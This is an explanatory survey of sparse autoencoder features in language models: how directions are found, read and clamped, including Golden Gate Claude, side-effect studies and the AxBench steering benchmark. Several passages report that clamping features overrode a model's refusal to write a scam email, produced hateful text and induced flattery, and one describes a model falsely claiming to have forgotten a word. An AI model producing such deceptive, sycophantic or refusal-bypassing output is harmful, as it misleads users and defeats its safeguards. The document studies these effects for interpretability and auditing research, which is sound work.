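# Steering, monitoring and auditing language models with sparse autoencoder features

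## How concepts inside a model are found, read and changed

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into a large number of separate units called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in computer code and flattery. Researchers now use such features to change what a model writes, to classify the text it receives and produces, and to look for hidden or unwanted tendencies before a developer releases it. Simpler techniques can do much of this too. Both approaches rely on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers a model computes.

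### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer, the standard design for such models, in a way that suits interpretation. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The original list plus everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

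A direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed proportion in which its numbers rise and fall together, may carry meaning. A single number has no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights of every layer to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In the classic example from word vectors, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which each concept has its own direction and an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

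The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis, and probably only partly true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak version (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are), and cites work showing that the strong version fails for some models. Days of the week are a well-known difficult case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found them arranged in a circle on a two-dimensional plane, and that editing the activation within that plane changed the model's answers, though how to interpret the circle is still in dispute.

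### Starting from a named concept

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) called their approach top-down. They started with a concept that people already have a word for and looked for its representation in the model.

The researcher first collects contrasting examples. For a concept such as risk, these are short scenarios that vary in risk, each inside a prompt that asks how much risk the scenario contains. For a behaviour such as honesty, each instruction is given twice, once in a prompt that calls for the behaviour and once in a reference prompt that does not. The researcher then runs the model on these prompts, records its activations, usually at the last token before it answers, and fits a direction to the activations. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

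Zou and colleagues mostly fitted the direction by pairing up activations, taking the difference within each pair, and finding the line along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). This method needs no labels, but with so few examples it sometimes picks out a superficial property that the sample happens to share. They also list a simpler option, which is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. A direction computed directly from labelled activations in this way is called a dense direction.

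Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Three positive reviews give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), with an average of (4, 2). Three negative reviews give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0), with an average of (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 1).

To read the concept in a new activation, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number for the concept and add the results. The three known positive reviews score 13, 18 and 11, and the three known negative ones score 5, 1 and 6. The midpoint of the two averages, 9, is a natural cut-off. A new review with activation (1, 3) scores 3×1 + 1×3 = 6, so it counts as negative.

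Steering changes the concept by adding its direction to the activation, and the model then carries on computing from the edited numbers. Here, (1, 3) + (3, 1) = (4, 4), which scores 16. Subtracting the direction lowers the score instead. Removing the activation's entire component along the direction leaves (−0.8, 2.4), which scores exactly zero. These scores follow from arithmetic, but only an experiment can show whether adding the direction makes the model write more cheerful text.

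The reading step of this procedure uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version to see what each layer of a network makes available. A recent example, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), uses a difference of averages, fitted to 1,600 sentences, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with a cut-off of zero. In the toy example, a cut-off of zero would classify all six reviews as positive, so where the cut-off is placed matters as well as the direction.

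Probes can recover information that a model's answers do not show. Zou and colleagues tested theirs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Ordinary scoring was 32 percent accurate on average across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. Choosing the answer with the probe's highest truthfulness reading gave 57 to 61 percent, depending on the examples used to find the probe's direction.

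Even an accurate probe shows only a correlation. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read off an untrained, randomly initialised network, so a probe may pick up something the trained model never uses. Probes should also often be compared with a stronger baseline than chance. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on how models rank competing instructions, the best probe reached 0.97, only 17 points better than a prediction from surface features of the prompt. Zou and colleagues list three tests to add to correlation: stimulating or suppressing the direction to see how behaviour changes, removing it to see what the model loses, and then restoring it to see whether the loss is repaired.

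There is a further complication, which is that the best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering. In the toy example, suppose the reviews within each group varied a great deal in their first number (variance 9) and little in their second (variance 1). A good detector would discount the noisy first number. Dividing each part of (3, 1) by its variance gives (1/3, 1), which separates the groups better but points mostly along the number in which they differ least. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

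w = (C + kI)⁻¹ m

Here m is the difference of averages, C describes the spread within each group, I is the identity matrix, and k sets how far to correct for the spread. When k is very large, the formula gives m, up to its length. The paper compared the directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable.

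*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also found that a direction computed as the difference between average activations for true and false statements told the two apart about as accurately as logistic regression (a standard trained classifier), and had more influence on the model's output. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, three standard methods for finding a direction all separated the classes cleanly but gave very different directions. Their average similarities were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same line and 0 means a right angle. A concept may therefore not have a single direction.

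### Starting from the model's parts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. They proposed that its basic units are features, which correspond to directions, and that weights join features into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In one circuit, detectors for windows and wheels combine to form a car detector. The researchers also built a replacement for the neurons that detect curves, setting all its weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original.

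The obstacle was that many neurons mean several things at once. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one concept also picks up a little of others, which is called interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90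 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. In this arrangement, a feature with strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. Setting negative readings to zero removes the larger errors, and the smaller ones seldom add up because features are rarely present together. The researchers said they did not know how far these findings apply to real networks.

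If superposition is right, looking at neurons one at a time will not work, and researchers first have to recover the hidden directions. Sharkey and colleagues describe bottom-up work as three steps: break the network into components, describe what each component does, and check the description. They say this approach "identifies the roles of network components", while the other approach "identifies network components for given roles".

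Zou and colleagues originally defined the two terms by what is studied. In their definition, bottom-up research studies neurons, circuits and mechanisms, and top-down research studies representations, meaning patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. The two definitions classify sparse autoencoder features differently. A feature is a direction across many neurons, so it is a representation and counts as top-down for Zou and colleagues. It counts as bottom-up for Sharkey and colleagues because nobody names it before training produces it. This ambiguity contributes to later arguments over which approach deserves credit for a result. Here, "top-down" and "bottom-up" refer to whether a method starts from a named concept or from the model's parts.

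### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with a single layer, and Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. Training uses no labels, only a very large number of recorded activations. Write x for one activation. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activity for each feature i:

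fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights eᵢ form a small probe of their own, and the offset bᵢ sets how strong the match has to be. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which is how a feature can be fully off. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

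loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ, that pushes most features to zero. It multiplies each feature's activity by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of that feature's direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or which features are active.

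This worked example has two dimensions and four invented features. The activation for the word "delicious" in a restaurant review is x = (4, 2.4). Every offset bᵢ is −0.2, and c is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Direction | Before ReLU | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| praise | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| legal language | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.8 | 0 |
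| complaint | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.96 | 0 |

Two features are on, and the activation becomes

(4, 2.4) = 2.0 × (1, 0) + 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.32, 0.16)

or some food, some praise, and an error. Why accept the error, when activities of 2.2 and 3.0 would rebuild the activation perfectly? The reason is the charge for activity. With λ = 0.64, the perfect version has a loss of 3.33 and the slightly wrong one 3.20. Rebuilding the same vector from "food" and "legal language" would also be exact, but would need more activity in total, for a loss of 4.10. The penalty thus selects economical descriptions and makes them a little too weak.

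Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction error makes the model's predictions worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, after which GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

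Later designs address particular faults. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on inputs where it should because a more specific one activates instead. In a test on features for the first letters of words, they cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

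None of this proves that the features are the model's own units. Shi and colleagues stress that a large dictionary supplies candidate directions and that the researcher chooses its size. In a troubling control, they also found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The features also depend on the training text. In work reviewed by Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them.

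### How features get their labels

An autoencoder's features are numbered but have no names. The usual way to name a feature is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model writes a short description from the passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method to several models and autoencoder designs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates the description from the feature's decoder direction.

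A feature's label is a guess that needs checking. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand activations of each of four chosen features matched the proposed label. Strong activations matched well, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept appears. This matters for monitoring, because a feature can match its label every time it activates and still miss most appearances of the concept.

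Top examples can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction quite differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even arbitrary directions often yield plausible descriptions. One way to check a label is to intervene on the feature, for instance by clamping it (fixing its activity at a chosen value), and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

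### Four questions to put to any method

Most work on steering, monitoring and auditing combines these elements. A method's name is a poor guide to what its users did, so it is more useful to ask four questions.

1. Where does the direction come from? It may come from labelled contrasts, from an autoencoder trained without labels, or from both, as when a researcher uses labelled examples to pick one feature out of a million.

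2. Who names the concept, and when? With a dense direction, a person names it first and can find only what they thought to look for. With a feature, the name comes afterwards, usually from a language model. That leaves room for surprises and for wrong names.

3. Does anyone trace a circuit? Steering shows that a direction affects the output without showing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it. Autoencoders break up activations, and the mechanisms that produce those activations need further analysis. A result can therefore depend on features and involve no circuit at all.

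4. What counts as success? A detector needs accuracy on new data. A steering method needs the intended effect at a tolerable cost to everything else. An audit has to turn up a tendency that is really there. Sharkey and colleagues set the bar highest for practical claims: a fair comparison with competing methods, on realistic tasks that nobody has picked to flatter the result.

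## Golden Gate Claude and steering with a single feature

For about 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The company produced this behavior by holding one sparse autoencoder feature, out of roughly 34 million, at a high value while the model ran. It did not retrain the model or put any instruction in its prompt.

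Anthropic gave examples of the model's typical replies. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car eager to cross the bridge in fog. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison described asking the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it told him to pour the chocolate over the bridge and added that "the bridge will remain accessible for pedestrians to walk along it".

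People have since used the demonstration to argue for bottom-up interpretability. The steering step is almost the same as with a dense direction, though the researchers got the direction in a different way.

### How the researchers found the feature

Templeton and colleagues had published the method earlier the same week, on 21 May 2024. (The paper also appeared as a preprint in May 2026, so some citations give that year.) They trained their three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The autoencoders' training data contained no images and no text in the dialogue format people use with Claude, but the bridge feature still activated on pictures of the bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

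Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the researchers searched with prompts. In the simplest version, they ran one short text through the model, picked a token, and read the automatic labels of the features most active there. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The autoencoder had produced all five without labels, and a person who already had the bridge in mind then chose one.

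For other concepts, the strongest features often concerned punctuation or wording. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts that shared the concept and a few that lacked it, and kept only the features that were active on every prompt with the concept and none without it. This filter mattered most for images, where some features were active on almost any picture. After the researchers discarded the features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature was the strongest one for a picture of the bridge.

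Such a search can find only what the autoencoder has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder. A concept was more likely to have a feature if it appeared often in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features. Larger autoencoders also divide concepts more finely. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Which feature counts as "the" feature for a concept therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

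### Clamping, step by step

To steer with feature j, Templeton and colleagues did the following at every token, including the tokens of the user's own message:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer, pass the activation x through the autoencoder, and get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂.
3. Rebuild the activation with feature j fixed at a chosen value a and all other features as they were.
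4. Add the error back and let the remaining layers run on the result.

The error has to go back in because a model running on reconstructions alone would get worse before anyone had steered anything.

The procedure looks elaborate, but most of it cancels out. The reconstruction is a constant plus each feature's activity times its direction, and clamping changes only one term of that sum, from fⱼ(x) dⱼ to a dⱼ. The new reconstruction is therefore

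x̂′ = x̂ + (a − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

and with the error added back, the new activation is

x′ = x̂′ + ε = x + (a − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

The other features, the constant and the error cancel out, so clamping adds only the feature's direction, multiplied by the chosen value minus the current activity. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the same form for its edits. If the feature is inactive, fⱼ(x) is zero and x′ = x + a dⱼ, which is ordinary vector addition.

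For example, in the restaurant review from the previous section, the activation for "delicious" was (4, 2.4), with "praise" active at 2.8 and "complaint" inactive.

| Clamp | Vector added | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| praise, from 2.8 to 5 | 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) | (5.32, 4.16) |
| praise, from 2.8 to 0 | −2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.68, −2.24) | (2.32, 0.16) |
| complaint, from 0 to 5 | 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−4, 3) | (0, 5.4) |

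Recomputing the full reconstruction gives the same answer. With the praise feature set to 5, the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), and adding back the error of (0.32, 0.16) gives (5.32, 4.16).

The last row also shows how steering can cause side effects. If we run the encoder again on (0, 5.4), "complaint" comes out at 3.04 instead of 5, because the original activation pointed away from it and part of the push went into cancelling that. We didn't steer "praise" or "legal language", but they rose from 2.8 to 6.55 and from 0 to 5.2 because their encoder weights overlap with the direction we added. Four features in two dimensions are very crowded, but directions in a real model also overlap because of superposition.

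Templeton and colleagues gave clamp values as multiples of the highest activity the feature had reached on the autoencoder's training data. With the bridge feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10. A feature's activity is never negative in normal use, but it can be clamped to a negative value, which subtracts the feature's direction. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the output typically became unusable, for instance repeating one token endlessly.

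The researchers usually got interesting results only when they set the feature to a value outside its normal range. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, while a concept normally activates several related features together.

Clamping a feature to many times its maximum activation has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed multiple of its direction. If the feature's maximum is M and its natural activation lies between 0 and M, clamping it to 10M adds between 9M and 10M times the direction. The two methods differ more at low strengths, because clamping to M adds M times the direction where the feature is inactive and nothing where it is already at its maximum.

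### What the clamped features did

Some of the other results are harder to explain as the crude promotion of a few words, which could account for the model's talk about the bridge. In several programming languages, one feature became active on many kinds of code error, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs. It did not respond to a misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 3 times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. In one variant, the model rewrote the code correctly, though the researchers warned that this result depended on details of the prompt.

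Another feature was active on functions that perform addition. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the addition feature to 5 times its maximum activation. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

The researchers also steered features connected with safety. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote a scam email when they set the relevant feature to 10 times its maximum activation. When they set a feature for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum, the model congratulated a user for inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". These results show that the features can influence the output, but not that the model uses them in the same way when nobody intervenes. The researchers themselves described the hateful text they got from one feature as something they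 had forced on a model trained to resist it.

### Would a dense direction have worked as well?

Steering uses the same arithmetic wherever the direction comes from, so the natural comparison for a feature is a dense direction made from the same examples. Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases where feature steering had already worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. They computed the dense direction as a difference of averages from those examples and added multiples of it to the model's activations. They adjusted the strength by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output turned to nonsense.

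The dense direction steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine production), only the feature gave useful results. The researchers also looked at the texts that scored highest along the dense directions and could not interpret any of them.

The five wins and two ties are weaker evidence for features than they seem. The researchers chose the seven cases because the feature had worked, so the comparison could not include a case in which only the dense direction succeeded. They also judged the outputs informally and did not search the strengths systematically. One or two examples are also very few for computing a dense direction. In the toy reviews of the previous section, subtracting one negative review from one positive review can give (3, −1) or (3, 3), depending on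 the pair. Those directions are 63 degrees apart. The average over all six reviews gives (3, 1). A feature avoids this problem because its direction comes from a vast number of unlabelled activations, and the examples are used only to choose the feature.

Templeton and colleagues noted that most applications allow more than a handful of examples, and that dense directions might then work as well as features or better. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but one run supplies millions of directions, and each new concept then takes only a few prompts. The researchers, however, expected features to be most useful for discovery, because training without labels can turn up a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

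In their example, a minor case of dishonesty, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It claimed that it had, though a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its context. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Most people would have tried honesty first with either method, but the researchers said they might not have predicted the conflict feature.

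### Measuring the side effects

A few striking conversations cannot show how reliable steering is or what side effects it has. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus, Alex Tamkin and colleagues, measured both. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave it multiple-choice tests. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge (MMLU and PubMedQA). The others measured social bias (BBQ) and the model's choices on abortion and immigration.

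Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the knowledge scores for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are in the same units as in the first paper, setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum put it well outside the usable range. That would not matter for a demonstration meant to make the model keep returning to the bridge, but it would matter for a product.

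Within the range, steering often had the expected effect, along with others that nobody had expected. These are some of the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature label | Related test | Less related test |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias score up 10% | age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers up 50% | anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
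| Left-wing political ideologies | anti-abortion answers down 47% | – |

The gender feature raised age bias more than it raised gender bias. The anti-abortion feature changed answers on immigration far more than a feature about immigration did, which changed them by 3.9 percent. Turning up "gender bias awareness" in the hope of a fairer model could also make the model more biased. Durmus and colleagues pointed out that a feature's label describes the topic of the texts on which the feature is active, but not whether the output will become more or less biased.

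The most encouraging results came from two features labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning either one up tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature reduced the age bias score by 17 percent and the overall bias score by about 3 percent, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark.

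The study covered only 29 features out of millions, used only multiple-choice questions, and estimated each answer from ten samples, which made the results noisy. It did not compare features with dense directions. In a small preliminary experiment, Durmus and colleagues compared feature steering with prompting and found the two about equally effective and specific. They concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

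### The Eiffel Tower in a smaller model

Because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are private, outsiders could not repeat the demonstration on the same model. One later attempt used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and tried to steer it toward the Eiffel Tower instead. A published autoencoder for layer 15 had one clear feature for the tower, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77.

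The usable range of steering strengths was narrow and varied with the prompt. On the question "Who are you?", adding 8 units of the feature's direction made the model present itself as a large metal structure, and 11 units produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 units had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Above 20 units, or about four times the feature's maximum, the output was almost always nonsense.

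The replication could not determine why Anthropic was able to steer at ten times the feature's maximum, but it did show that multiples of the maximum are a poor unit for comparing models. Activations at layer 15 of Llama have a length of roughly 15, and ten times the feature's maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the activation. The best strength was around half the length of a typical activation. The size of the model and the choice of feature may also have affected how strongly Anthropic could steer.

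In the main test, a second language model gave each answer to 400 prompts three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The baseline was the same model without steering, but with a system prompt to mention the tower in every reply.

| | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Combined score | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following instructions. The harmonic mean of its three average grades would be about 1.0, but its combined score is much lower because the test took the harmonic mean for each answer separately. An answer therefore scored zero if it failed completely on any one point, for example by mentioning the tower in broken prose or by answering fluently without it.

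Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount to it made the model mention the Eiffel Tower more often without lowering the other grades. Penalising repetition and sampling less randomly made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once helped only marginally more, perhaps because the features were redundant or because the search for the best eight strengths was too noisy. None of these changes worked as well as the one-paragraph system prompt.

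Steering one concept in one model doesn't show how well feature steering works in general. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, ranked feature steering below simple baselines, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which also used clamping, found that it can beat them.

### Why a feature's label may not predict its effect

The autoencoder's design is part of the explanation. The encoder weights eⱼ determine when a feature is active. Steering adds the decoder direction dⱼ to the activation, and the model's later layers determine how that addition changes the output. The training loss contains no term for that output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature therefore describes when the encoder activates it, not necessarily what adding dⱼ does to the output.

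For a small change, one can write the effect on some output F, such as the probability of a particular word, as

change in F ≈ (a − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ · ∇F(x)

The last factor, the gradient, measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. Observing when a feature is active gives no direct information about the gradient. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, an activation has two numbers that are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output.

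Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked features by how well their activity predicted the answer on tasks of this kind. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held more widely. Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases where removal had any effect. A linear probe was right in 17 to 35 percent of them, which is worse than guessing, partly because the probe often predicted no change and the researchers counted this as a miss.

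In 2024, Templeton and colleagues saw signs that the most active features are not always the ones that most affect a model's output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento). The features that mattered most included ones for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers, though the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

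The gradient reliably predicts the effect of steering only for small changes. Guo and colleagues found that its predictions were reasonably good when they steered at a feature's maximum activity, but at five times the maximum, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude steer even more strongly, so one has to run the model to see the effect.

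Steering at high strengths can change the kind of effect as well as its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on "as an AI" disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding more of the feature eventually removed them. At an intermediate strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, a comparable feature produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we".

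They also found that the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, can detect no problems even when the variety of words has fallen to a third of normal. Some published "usable ranges" may therefore be too generous.

The effect also varies with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the model's predictions changed. Few features pushed the predictions in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though usually spread over several directions. Features involved in an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had scattered effects, presumably because the word to be copied was different each time. The Golden Gate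 Bridge is a favourable case for steering because the desired output is much the same whatever the user asks.

Some steering side effects are predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each effect was and how many later features it disturbed. As in the toy example, a later feature changes roughly in proportion to the overlap between the added direction and what that feature is sensitive to, so a direction with many close neighbours should disturb more features. Statistics computed before steering, such as how crowded a feature's surroundings are, helped predict the side effects. In GPT-2-small, features that looked clean in advance had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer later features. In the other three models, the benefit was partial, and the most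 useful statistic differed from model to model.

Another response is to choose features by more than their activity. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly track the input or mainly affect the output, and uses this to select which ones to steer.

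## Using labelled examples to choose which features to steer

For Golden Gate Claude, people found one suitable feature by hand. Routine steering requires picking the right feature out of thousands or millions for every new concept, and a feature's label is often a poor guide to what the feature does. Researchers have therefore added other methods, such as using texts that people have tagged to choose features, testing how each feature changes the output, and adjusting the steering direction itself through training. These additions have raised feature steering's scores considerably, but they make it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the autoencoder.

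### The AxBench scores

Most of this work responds to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods. Its concepts come from the published labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method has to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on the same three points as in the Eiffel Tower test: concept, instruction and fluency.

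An answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each concept. These are their average scores for the 9-billion-parameter chat model, at two of its layers:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
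| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Feature that best detects the concept in labelled text | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction.

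When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved but the steering scores hardly changed. Guo and colleagues later found a similar gap. When they steered with the features whose activity was most strongly related to the model's answer, the effect was about a hundredth of the size predicted from that statistical relationship.

### Features that detect and features that produce

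*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that many of the features used for steering in AxBench were the wrong ones. It distinguished input features, which respond to something in the text the model is reading, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce particular words.

To measure the two roles, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They do this by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions, a shortcut known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

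For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It is close to 1 if steering makes the model almost certain to write one of the feature's own words, and close to 0 if steering has no such effect. The test takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled text.

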